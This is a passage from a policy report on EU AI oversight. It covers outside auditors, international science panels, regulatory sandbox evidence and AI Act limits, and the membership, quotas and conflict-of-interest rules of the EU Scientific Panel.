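Auditors also need to agree on what counts as a good result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. For instance, a tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Without such standards, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

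Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, asked what role remains for government testing if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside firms. One role could be to check the auditors by repeating a sample of their tests, which would take far fewer people than testing every model from scratch.

The EU's AI Office could do this with its existing powers. The Commission could demand a copy of an auditor's report if it needed the report to assess a provider's compliance. This could apply to Meta, which has promised in Washington to hire an auditor but refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for outside evaluators.

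The Commission and the six companies may also compete for the same experts. The Commission checks outside experts' contracts from the previous 12 months, so a firm that audits OpenAI under the accord in 2027 might be unable to evaluate Google's models for the Commission until a year after its OpenAI contract ends. If the companies hire most of the qualified firms, the Commission will have fewer to choose from.

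### Panels that serve all governments

The argument for an international panel is that countries cannot agree on what to do about a technology until they agree on the facts. A regulator's own experts are less suited to establishing shared facts, because a company or a foreign government may suspect them of building a case for enforcement.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the work, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate members of an advisory panel. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The reports review research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce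 them, but do not recommend particular policies.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a broader subject, including the economy, human rights and culture. The General Assembly established it in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* and IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. The members come from countries as far apart politically as the United States, Russia, Israel and Iran. The General Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity.

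The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must report every year. It released its first findings on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office and just before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as policy-relevant but not "policy-prescriptive". The panel plans to update the report during the year and add briefs on particular developments, such as its September assessment of the breach at Hugging Face. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

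Neither group of experts can test a model against its developer's wishes or oblige a government to respond to findings it dislikes. At the launch in July, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments not to wait. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), and added that what happened next was "up to all of us".

Supporters would reply that so many governments would never have agreed to a panel with power over policy. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cannot make any country cut its emissions, but its reports have given treaty negotiators a common set of facts since 1990. There is a small sign of influence in AI as well. In a statement on the UK Parliament's website, a minister cited the 2025 safety report's warning about risks from the models themselves when explaining why AISI would test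 models from every country. The government may have wanted to do this anyway, but the report gave it a source that other countries had helped to write.

The international reports could save the EU's Scientific Panel a good deal of work. If 100 other experts have just reviewed all the research on loss of control, the panel can spend its limited time on particular models instead of repeating the review. The reports could also help the AI Office if a provider dismissed a risk as speculation. They would not be enough for a qualified alert about a concrete risk, because that requires facts about a specific model.

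However, some people work for several of these bodies. Bengio leads the international report and also sits on AISI's advisory board, according to AISI. If the institute and the report agree about a danger, a government should not assume that their conclusions are entirely independent.

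## Do regulatory sandboxes work, and do they reach foundation models?

Regulatory sandboxes have existed since 2016, but researchers have published few studies of their effects. The best evidence comes from British finance, and it mainly shows that participants raised more money. AI sandboxes are newer, and under the AI Act a foundation model can enter one only as part of an AI system.

### The British financial sandbox

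The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, lets selected companies test new products on a limited set of customers. Each test lasts six months, and each company has a case officer who helps it design the test and understand the rules. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined whether taking part helped companies raise capital.

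By April 2019 the FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups. The researchers left out firms with incomplete records and those that belonged to large companies such as HSBC, so their main sample was 56 firms.

The first comparison was between firms that had entered the sandbox and firms that would enter later. For example, if one firm entered in November 2016 and another in July 2018, their funding can be compared over the months when only the first was in the sandbox. On average, firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entry, an increase of roughly $700,000.

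The researchers then matched 54 of the firms with 158 others that never entered. The matched firms were similar in age, location, line of business and stage of development, and had a chief executive of the same sex. The difference was again about 15%.

Entry also raised a firm's chance of getting any new capital in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%:

3.1 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 0.5

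The chance therefore rose by about half, although most firms still raised nothing in most quarters. This result is easier to interpret than the 15%, which is based on the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. The researchers added one because many quarters had no funding and zero has no logarithm, but the resulting percentage can depend on whether the money is counted in dollars or in millions. They report that other ways of handling the zeros did not change their conclusions.

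The effect on funding was largest in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents than comparable firms.

The main difficulty is that the FCA selected firms with real innovations that would benefit consumers, and investors might have backed such firms anyway. Matching cannot fully solve this, because two companies of the same age in the same business may have very different products. Comparing early and late entrants is more convincing, since the FCA eventually chose all of them. But a firm may apply just when it is ready to launch, which is also when it needs money. Cornelli and colleagues found no unusual rise in funding before entry. This makes the sandbox a more likely cause, but a firm preparing its first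 launch might not have looked for investors any earlier.

Investors may also have diverted some of the extra money from firms outside the sandbox. The researchers consider this unlikely because the deals were tiny compared with total British venture capital, which was about £3.8 billion in 2016. That reasoning is good for the market as a whole, but an investor choosing between two payment apps may still prefer the one the FCA accepted. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that policymakers surveyed by the World Bank gave mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition.

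### What the funding studies cannot show

A company can attract investors, survive for years and win patents even if its product harms customers. To find out whether sandboxes make products safer, researchers would have to compare harm to customers, such as losses or complaints, from sandbox products and from similar products outside the sandbox. In 2020 Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to judge how sandboxes affect consumers or financial stability.

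How much regulators learn from a trial is even harder to measure. The test is whether they later make better decisions, for example by spotting a dangerous product sooner, and officials' own reports of having learned a great deal are not enough to show this. The British studies did not examine whether regulators' later decisions improved.

The timing of the investments gives some reason for caution. Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, when firms were normally still testing their products, so investors were responding to the FCA's decision to admit a firm rather than to the results of the trial. The researchers see admission as useful information about a firm's quality. But Ahern describes what critics call "risk-washing", in which taking part may make a product look safer than it has been shown to be.

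The results are also a poor guide to how sandboxes would affect the largest AI developers. The increase was greatest for small, young firms, and smaller if the chief executive had a background in financial law. A company like Google already has lawyers who know the rules and does not need a regulator's attention to find investors.

Few people in the field think the evidence is sufficient. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note based on a workshop and written comments from researchers, officials and lawyers, notes that legislators have spread sandboxes across many areas of law "without much replicable proof of their effects". One contributor objected to calling sandboxes laboratories, because a typical one has no research question, hypothesis or reproducible method, and proposed that each applicant state which specific problem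 its project would help clarify. Several others wanted authorities to publish failures, which often reveal more about weak safeguards than successes do.

### AI sandboxes so far

The United Kingdom and Norway had sandboxes for AI products before the AI Act, according to Marcelin. Data-protection authorities run both, so they mainly check whether a product uses personal data lawfully, and a product that passes can still give dangerous advice.

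Trials based on the AI Act began in 2025. Ahern describes the Spanish trial. The Federal Network Agency's *AI regulatory sandboxes* page describes a German simulation and EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare their sandboxes.

| Trial | Testing period | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | From April 2025 | 12 high-risk systems, chosen from 44 applications | Guides to complying with the Act, December 2025 |
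| Germany | May 2025 to March 2026 | Two medical AI products in a simulated sandbox | Final report and a guide to the rules for AI medical devices |
| EUSAiR | October 2025 to June 2026 | Places for up to 90 products, in real or simulated tests | Feedback for future sandboxes |

The Spanish systems included a credit-rating tool, a facial recognition system, software for transcribing emergency communications and a tool that checks job applications against a post's requirements. The organisers chose a varied group so that they would learn about many sectors. Innovation or technical complexity counted for only 20% of an applicant's score. Spain's data-protection agency and its medicines agency also took part.

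The guides are the best evidence so far that an AI sandbox can teach a regulator something useful to others. Spain turned away 32 of its 44 applicants, but those companies can read the guides, as can companies in other countries. The guides also appeared ten months before the first harmonised standard. The guides do not show that the 12 systems in the sandbox became safer, because nobody compared those systems with similar ones outside it. The Spanish government has praised the results, but it was judging its own project. Ahern also warned that the standards might conflict with how authorities had interpreted the Act in a sandbox. Companies that had followed the early advice would then have to change their products again.

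The German project shows less about how companies behave, since a simulation does not carry the same legal or commercial risks as a real sandbox. But it let three authorities practise working together on the same product, which they will have to do in a real one.

Most countries were far behind Spain. Marcelin cites Ahern's August 2025 count, based on information from June, in which one country had a working sandbox, five were preparing one, four had declared that they would, and 16 had not made their plans public. These figures add up to 26, although the EU has 27 members. Marcelin was still using this count in April 2026, four months before the original deadline. Since then, Spain has finished its pilot, and in November the Commission adopted common rules for all AI Act sandboxes. Countries without a sandbox now have about eight months until the new deadline in August 2027. The AI Office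 must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should make their progress easier to follow.

### Why the AI Act's sandboxes stop at systems

The EU AI Act's sandboxes are almost certainly open only to AI systems, not to GPAI models. Article 57 sets them up for "innovative AI systems" that are not yet on the market, and the definition of a sandbox also covers systems but not GPAI models. The selection criteria in the November regulation likewise refer to the innovative character of an AI system. A recital in that regulation, reprinted in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), would let "any provider" within the scope of the Act apply. This could be read to include companies that develop models, since the Act also calls them providers, but a recital cannot extend the article it explains.

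The benefits of participating are also designed for systems. An exit report can speed up the conformity assessment of a high-risk system, but GPAI models do not undergo one. A national authority also could not give a developer much certainty about its model, because only the Commission supervises GPAI models.

The timing is also mismatched, because sandboxes are for products that have not been released, and the Act places few duties on models at that stage. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer might cite this definition to resist an early evaluation by the AI Office. The Office could reply that the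 Act requires developers to notify it of very large models before release, so legislators cannot have meant to ignore unreleased models completely.

An ordinary chatbot could qualify for a sandbox, since sandboxes are not limited to high-risk systems. If the same company built the chatbot and its model, the AI Office would usually supervise both under Article 75(1). The chatbot could then enter the Office's own sandbox, if it opens one. When the Omnibus was still a proposal, the law firm CMS expected that sandbox from 2028, but the final text gives no date. Smaller companies would have priority over the developers of the most powerful models, and those developers might not apply anyway because taking part is voluntary.

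### A medical assistant and a frontier model

Suppose a start-up with 20 employees builds an assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and tells a nurse how urgent each case is. The assistant runs on a large American company's model, which the start-up accesses through an API. The start-up takes the assistant into its national sandbox, where the medicines agency helps supervise the trial.

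The authority could first test the assistant on old cases whose outcomes are known, to see how often it rates an emergency as harmless and whether it does so more often for patients who write in a second language. The authority could then check in a clinic whether nurses notice the mistakes or simply accept the assistant's rating. A test of the model alone would not answer these questions, because they are about a particular product in use.

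A small trial would still miss rare errors. Suppose the assistant makes no dangerous mistake with 300 patients. If its true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about one time in 20:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The authority therefore could not rule out an error rate close to 1%, or about 1,000 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 patients. Although the trial could show that the assistant was bad, it could not prove the assistant safe enough for a whole country.

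The authority could also learn something about the underlying model by asking the start-up to run the same old cases on a competitor's model. If the mistakes disappeared, the first model would be the likely cause, and the authority could ask the Scientific Panel for help through the AI Office. But the start-up has neither the model's weights nor its training records, and the American company has not joined the sandbox. That company could also replace the model with a new version a month after the trial, and the exit report would then describe an assistant that had since changed.

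Now suppose the American company has just trained a frontier model. The model has no single intended use, so there is no clinic to observe and no obvious group of users. The main worries are that it might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and nobody should test those dangers on the public. Officials would need an isolated test environment, the model's weights and specialists in each field. A national sandbox authority would probably have none of these, and it could not admit the model to its sandbox anyway.

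The company could apply to the sandbox with a chatbot built on the model. Officials might then learn whether the chatbot gives teenagers harmful advice or invents medical facts. They would see the model with its filters on and used as its developer intended, so they would learn little about what a thief could do with the weights.

A sandbox that admitted the model itself would offer officials much more. They could watch the company's tests before release, compare early versions with the final one, and find out which safeguards the company had tried and abandoned. At present the AI Office receives a model report around the time of release, and the company decides what goes into it. In a supervised trial, officials could see how the company reached its conclusions while there was still time to change them.

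### Proposals to bring models in

Most proposals would bring sandboxes closer to foundation models without changing the legal definition. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem*, suggest building sandboxes into the EU's AI Factories, which give developers access to supercomputers and data centres for work on generative models. A European start-up could then get legal advice in the same place it trains its model. This would mainly help companies that need public computing power, which the largest American developers do not.

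Authorities could also give priority to highly novel systems, as the appliedAI Institute recommends, so that officials learn more from each trial. For instance, they might choose an agent that handles a company's invoices on its own over another tool for sorting job applications. Contributors to CybeRights Center's policy note similarly want sandboxes to keep up with agents and general-purpose systems. Officials would still study the product, but they would see more of what the newest models can do.

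The need to keep weights secret is a practical obstacle to any sandbox for models, because weights are among a developer's most valuable possessions. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) propose an isolated test environment that hides the weights from regulators but gives them tamper-resistant records of what a model does. Such a tool would not, however, change who may enter a legal sandbox.

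To admit models directly, legislators would have to amend the definition and Article 57, and they would probably put the AI Office in charge. They would also have to decide what to offer developers in return for sharing information. If they extended the present terms, a company that followed the Office's guidance in good faith would be safe from the Act's fines, which can reach 3% of turnover for a large developer. Those terms would be generous, because the Office can often demand the information anyway.

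Supporters could fairly reply that officials who make a formal demand get only what they know to ask for, while engineers in a cooperative trial may volunteer a problem nobody else has noticed. But the Office already holds technical dialogues with developers without protecting them from fines. A better first step would be to open the Office's sandbox to a few large developers' products and examine the underlying models at the same time. The Office supervises both the products and the models, so this would need no change to the definition.

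### Lax authorities

A product that complies with the AI Act can be sold throughout the EU, so a company has a reason to seek out the most lenient authority. Ahern calls this sandbox arbitrage, and Longo and colleagues call it forum shopping. The makers of the medical assistant might open a branch in a country whose sandbox is known for quick trials and favorable exit reports, then show their report to authorities elsewhere. Governments also have a reason to be lenient, because they hope their sandboxes will attract AI companies.

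The main reply is that the November regulation gives all sandboxes the same basic selection criteria and templates. Authorities may add criteria or adjust the templates only if they can justify the change. A favourable exit report also counts for less than a licence would, because a notified body can still find that a medical device fails the requirements.

These rules reduce the danger but don't remove it, because two authorities can use the same template and still differ in how hard they look for problems. The regulation also aims at mutual recognition, meaning that authorities in one country should accept sandbox results from another. This saves honest companies from repeating their trials, but it makes a careless authority's report more useful to companies that want to avoid scrutiny.

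Longo and colleagues prefer that countries run joint sandboxes, which would leave companies fewer authorities to choose between. They suggest reserving a share of places for each country, or allocating places in proportion to applications, so that companies from the largest country do not take most of the places. Joint sandboxes would probably do more than common templates to prevent forum shopping, because officials from several countries would examine the same product together.

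Nobody yet knows how often companies will shop around for a sandbox. When Ahern counted, only Spain had a working one, so companies could not choose between countries. It will be better to look for signs of shopping after August 2027, for example by checking whether some countries attract many foreign applicants and rarely suspend a trial.

### Close relationships and uneven capacity

Officials who spend six months helping a company may start to want its product to succeed. At the extreme, this becomes regulatory capture, in which an authority serves the companies it is supposed to oversee. Article 57 adds to this risk by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". A minister who wanted the sandbox to attract investment might also object if an authority suspended half its trials, even if the suspensions were justified.

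Involving several authorities helps, because a data-protection agency has less reason to care whether the sandbox looks successful. CybeRights Center's contributors also suggest that other officials review a sandbox team's work to limit individual bias. Under the November regulation, the AI Board and the Commission are expected to evaluate sandboxes together and may use an independent body. They should use one, because otherwise the Commission and the member states on the Board will be judging schemes they run themselves.

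Not every country can staff a sandbox properly. Supervising the medical assistant requires people who understand language models, medical devices, data protection and discrimination law. Ahern points out that financial sandboxes have proved very demanding to run, even though they deal with a single sector. Without enough experts, officials may admit only a few companies or leave difficult questions unanswered. Companies may then shop around for a sandbox in another country, even if no country is deliberately lenient.

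Member states can share the work by running a joint sandbox, so that a small country can contribute two good specialists instead of trying to hire ten. Authorities can also use the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which have equipment and technical staff for testing AI in healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. These facilities can help test the medical assistant, but the authority still has to decide what the results mean under the law.

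Some of the money for sandboxes might do more good if spent on innovation hubs, where companies can ask regulators questions without a supervised trial. According to Ahern, the World Bank found that hubs may help far more small firms, and sooner. The AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission launched in October 2025, similarly answers companies' questions about the Act. A country with few specialists could answer simple questions through a hub and keep its sandbox for products that raise new problems. Officials would learn less from a hub, though, because they would hear a company describe its product without seeing the product fail.

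If the AI Office alone ran a sandbox for foundation models, developers could not choose among 27 national authorities, and the weakness of some of them would matter less. But the Office would be working closely with about ten very large companies whose models it might later have to restrict. The Office could separate the officials who advise a developer from those who investigate it, but it would then need enough specialists for two teams.

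## Who sits on the Scientific Panel, and how independent are they?

The people who know the most about foundation models have often worked for the companies that build them, or tested models for those companies. The Commission had to find 60 experts who understood the technology but did not depend on its makers. It also had to satisfy the member states, which wanted their own nationals on the panel.

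### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission invited applications from June to September 2025. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of influential research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight fields. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists them:

- evaluating models' capabilities, tendencies and effects
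- methods of assessing risk
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks
- risks from misuse and deployment, including weapons, manipulation and discrimination
- cyber offence
- providers' own cybersecurity
- emergent risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves
- measuring compute

More than 1,000 people applied, according to a Czech university's spokesman (Metro.cz, *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*), so at most 6% got a place. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Qualified candidates who were not selected went on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

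Nationality also mattered. Besides the 27 EU countries, the rules favour Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member and may have no more than three. The Commission can leave a country out if no qualified candidate applies or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. Nationals of the 30 countries must also hold at least four-fifths of the seats:

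0.8 × 60 = 48

Candidates from outside the EEA compete for the other 12 seats. They include Swiss candidates, because Switzerland is not in the EEA, although Zenner counted it among the countries that share the 48 seats.

The European Commission publishes the members' names and nationalities, which show that it followed the rules:

| | Rule for 60 seats | Published list |
|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA nationals | At least 48 | 49 |
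| Other nationals | At most 12 | 11 |
| EU and EEA countries with a member | 30, if qualified candidates apply | 29 (all except Liechtenstein) |
| Most members from one country | 3 | 3 |

Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three members each. Eleven members come from elsewhere, with two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

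### The people on the list

Most members work at universities. Others come from independent research organisations, civil society and bodies linked to the public sector. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studies the long-term effects of AI. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance.

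The academics range from computer scientists to lawyers and philosophers. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is a member. Walter Quattrociocchi, of Sapienza University in Rome, studies disinformation and polarisation. He argued in Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, an Italian news report, that people should learn how to measure the reliability of AI systems before delegating work to them.

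A smaller group specialises in testing the most advanced models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive people. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which searches for weaknesses in models' safeguards. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

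### National quotas or frontier specialists

Zenner objected to the quotas before the Commission had chosen anyone. The member states had to approve the regulation that set up the panel, and he believed they had used this power to secure seats for their nationals. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with the newest models. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in the rules, treat governments' recommendations with caution, and choose the best specialists from Europe and abroad. He also asked for members in their 20s and 30s who were working on frontier AI, instead of "a panel of retirees".

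There are good arguments for national coverage too. The panel helps national authorities as well as the AI Office, and an authority in Riga may find it easier to approach an expert who knows Latvian institutions. A model's safeguards may also work less well in Latvian or Maltese than in English, and a panel of specialists from London and San Francisco might not think to check. Governments will probably trust an alert more if they helped create the panel. The regulation's recitals also call for expertise in fundamental rights, equality and particular sectors, which a panel of model testers would lack.

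The quotas left the Commission more room than Zenner feared. One seat for each of the 29 countries on the list accounts for 29 seats, so the Commission could choose the other members without having to fill a gap on the map:

60 − 29 = 31

The Commission gave many of these seats to the kind of people Zenner wanted. Hobbhahn, Wijk and Gleave have all tested frontier models outside the companies that make them. Some members also provide both expertise and national coverage, such as Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is Ireland's only member.

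The list also gives some support to Zenner's worry about generalists. Iceland's only member, Halldóra Mogensen, is a former member of parliament, and Slovenia's, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, is an engineering professor who served as minister for digital transformation. They may be useful when the panel considers how a measure would work in practice, but their experience is closer to public policy than to model testing. The list does not give ages, so it does not show whether the Commission chose enough younger members.

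The quotas are also a poor measure of how well members know a country because they are based on nationality. Of the three Italians, only Quattrociocchi worked in Italy when the Commission chose them; the other two were at Oxford and Cambridge. Egypt's Sahar Abdelnabi, Ukraine's Maksym Andriushchenko and China's Zhijing Jin count as outsiders, although a German research institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, announced their selection. Counting by nationality makes it easier for a small country to find a qualified national, who may be working in a leading laboratory abroad, but that person will not necessarily know the country's companies or regulators.

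The quotas seem to have done the panel little harm overall. They would matter more if the Commission made the panel smaller, because one member from each of the 30 countries would fill a 30-seat panel.

### What members may not do and must declare

Under the European Commission's regulation, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or GPAI models during their term. They also may not have a contract with a provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

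The Commission left out that condition in its call for applications, which excluded anyone "in a contractual relationship" with a provider. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription. The regulation is the binding text, so the Commission has to decide which contracts matter. A consultancy contract with Google clearly does, unlike a subscription. A confidentiality agreement that lets a researcher test an unreleased model is harder to judge, because the researcher may want to keep that access.

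Candidates already had to be free of such ties when they applied, but a member may have left a provider shortly before that. The declaration of interests deals with such cases through disclosure. The form in the call covers the previous five years, as EFSA's declarations do. Candidates had to declare:

- jobs, consultancy, legal work and unpaid posts
- roles in an organisation's decisions or on its scientific advisory board
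- research support, including support for the institution where they work
- expert opinions given in legal or legislative proceedings, and positions in which they represented an interest

They also had to declare large current investments, relevant patents, and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, so his time there falls within the five years.

Commission officials decide whether a candidate's declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings or votes. Members must update their declaration when their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss those who break the rules.

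The Commission publishes the declarations, but it told candidates that it would ask search engines not to show them. This protects members' relatives, whose interests may appear on the forms. However, a journalist who searches for a member's name and "OpenAI" may miss the declaration unless they know where to look on the Commission's website.

Even so, the EU's panel is more open than the UN's. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the UN panel for naming its donors without publishing the amounts and conditions of their donations, or any declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They argued that scientists have to earn the public's trust by disclosing their interests, which the EU panel's members have at least had to do.

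### Experts whose employers work with AI companies

The ban on contracts applies to the member personally. If OpenAI pays an evaluation company to test a model, the contract is between the two companies, so the evaluator's employees have no contract with OpenAI. One of them could join the panel even if the evaluator earned most of its income from AI developers. The declaration should reveal the job, but a reader would still need to know who the evaluator's customers were.

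This is a realistic concern because evaluators depend on developers for access and may hesitate to accuse a company that can withdraw it. Apollo Research, for example, needed access from OpenAI to test its o1 model before the model's release in 2024. Evaluators also have a reason to be strict, since a tester who never finds anything loses credibility. None of this shows that Hobbhahn or any other member has broken a rule or favours a company.

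The Commission goes further when it checks the experts it appoints to evaluate models under Article 92, covering shared ownership and past contracts. Similar checks would make sense for the rapporteur and contributors who handle a provider's confidential documents for the panel.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued for a much stricter approach in its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*. It said AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace-safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL expected the Commission to find excellent experts without conflicts easily. If the Commission could not, ICCL suggested placing experts with conflicts on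 the Advisory Forum, whose members may represent interests.

Zenner, by contrast, noted that the best researchers often have some contact with industry through grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (adversarial testing). He considered this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. The AI Act is closer to his view because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, it requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts of interest, whereas ICCL considered them impossible to manage.

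Excluding everyone with industry contacts would deprive the panel of some of the few people who have examined models before release. But balance across 60 members does not help much when a rapporteur and two contributors do most of the work. If all three came from organisations that depended on one developer, the other 57 members could not correct the trio's reading of the documents, because they would not have seen them. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, and it should be strictest at that point. A member with ties to a company could still explain testing methods to colleagues without leading the work on that company's model.

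Ties to a provider's competitors also matter. Suppose a member's employer tests models for OpenAI, and the member drafts an alert about a Google model. Google could argue that the alert served its rival, even if the evidence was sound. ICCL warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. It cited *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a challenge that a drug company won before the Court of Justice in March 2024.

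Keeping members with conflicts out of a vote has a cost, however. If ten members had to abstain, an alert would still need 31 votes, now from the remaining 50:

31 ÷ 50 = 62%

A risk involving several leading developers could produce many such abstentions, because more members would have ties to at least one of them. The panel cannot change the required majority in its rules of procedure, because the regulation sets it. The Commission could amend the regulation so that the majority is based only on members who are free to vote.

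### Pay and dependence on the Commission

The Commission pays members who serve as rapporteur or contributor on tasks requested by the AI Office. It also covers travel and, where appropriate, living expenses. Members receive no salary from the panel, so few will depend on it for their income, which should make it easier for them to disagree with the AI Office.

The arrangement still gives the Office some influence over what members do. The Office pays a member to help design a benchmark at its request, but not to spend three weeks testing a model and drafting an alert on their own initiative. A university may count this unpaid work as research, but a small organisation has to find the money elsewhere. Members with generous employers or funders can therefore do more unrequested work, including warnings that the Office might not want to hear. Paying members for a fixed number of days a year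 to work on subjects of their own choice would reduce this problem.

The first terms run until mid-2028, and the Commission will decide who stays, so members who hope for a second term may also have an incentive not to criticise the AI Office openly. The regulation sets no criteria for renewal, and a member who lost a seat after a dispute could not easily show that the dispute was the reason. A longer, non-renewable term would remove this incentive, but it would also make it harder to bring in people who know the latest models.

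### Shared networks and causes

Members can also share an outlook without any company's involvement. According to the University of Cambridge, three members work at the Leverhulme Centre and two others used to. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, says ten members are affiliated with it. Even if the two groups didn't overlap, they would total 15 members, fewer than the 20 needed to support a request for a provider's documents or the 31 needed for an alert.

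The independence rules focus on ties to providers, so they do not exclude people who work for advocacy groups. Mantas Mazeika works at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that studies and campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI. When the Commission appointed him, CAIS described the panel's mandate as "squarely within" its objective of bringing AI safety research into governance. Mazeika serves in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from CAIS. But a company that disputed an alert about loss of control could cite his employer as a sign of bias, just as a campaigner could cite another member's past at OpenAI.

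The choice of fields also affects which risks get attention. Cyber offence has a field to itself, while discrimination and fundamental rights share one with biological weapons and loss of control. This partly reflects the panel's focus, under the AI Act, on GPAI models and systemic risks. The panel's agenda has so far been fairly broad. According to the European Commission, the special meeting in October concerned loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, but in November members also planned work on harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

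### The Lead Scientific Adviser

Alessandro Abate raises a different question about independence, because his second role is inside the AI Office. Abate, an Italian professor who studies how to prove that automated systems behave safely, joined the panel in June 2026. At the end of July, the Commission announced that the Office had appointed him as its Lead Scientific Adviser, The Brussels Times reported.

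Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed on 13 December 2024. In May 2025, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the post was still empty despite dozens of applications. The Commission announced Abate's appointment more than 19 months after the deadline. The adviser leads the Office's scientific work on GPAI models, particularly testing and evaluation. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) estimated the basic salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month.

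The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advertised the post as a temporary staff job. If Abate took it on those terms, he works for the body the panel is supposed to advise independently, and he must follow his superiors' instructions even though panel members may not take instructions from anyone. He could also vote for an alert and then advise the Office on whether to act on it, or help close an alert he had voted against.

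The Commission's page on the panel still listed him among the 60 members as of its 5 November update. It does not show whether he still votes or takes on tasks. He may have stepped back while remaining on the list, but his empty seat would then count against every alert. The contract rules do not clearly forbid the double role because they concern AI providers, not the Commission.

His academic work is also an example of industry money reaching into research. According to the University of Cambridge's *Alessandro Abate appointed to the Professorship of Control Engineering*, he co-directed a doctoral programme at Oxford named after the Ellison Institute of Technology, which was set up by Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle. Candidates for the panel had to declare research support of this kind, although running a doctoral programme is not the same as working for Oracle,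 which sells AI systems, and there is no evidence that it has influenced his judgement.

The Office benefits from a senior scientist who knows the panel's members and can explain their findings to officials, but he could do this without a seat on the panel. If he left, 48 of the remaining 59 members would be EU or EEA nationals, still more than four-fifths, and Italy would keep two members. The Commission could then appoint someone from the reserve list. If he stayed, it could at least publish the rules that keep his two roles apart.

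## Does the AI Office have the staff and the access to test models?

The AI Office has a small team of specialists and, since August 2026, the legal power to demand access to models on the EU market. But so far the EU has gained its best-known access to advanced models by negotiation, and the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), not the AI Office, did the testing.

### How many people work on models

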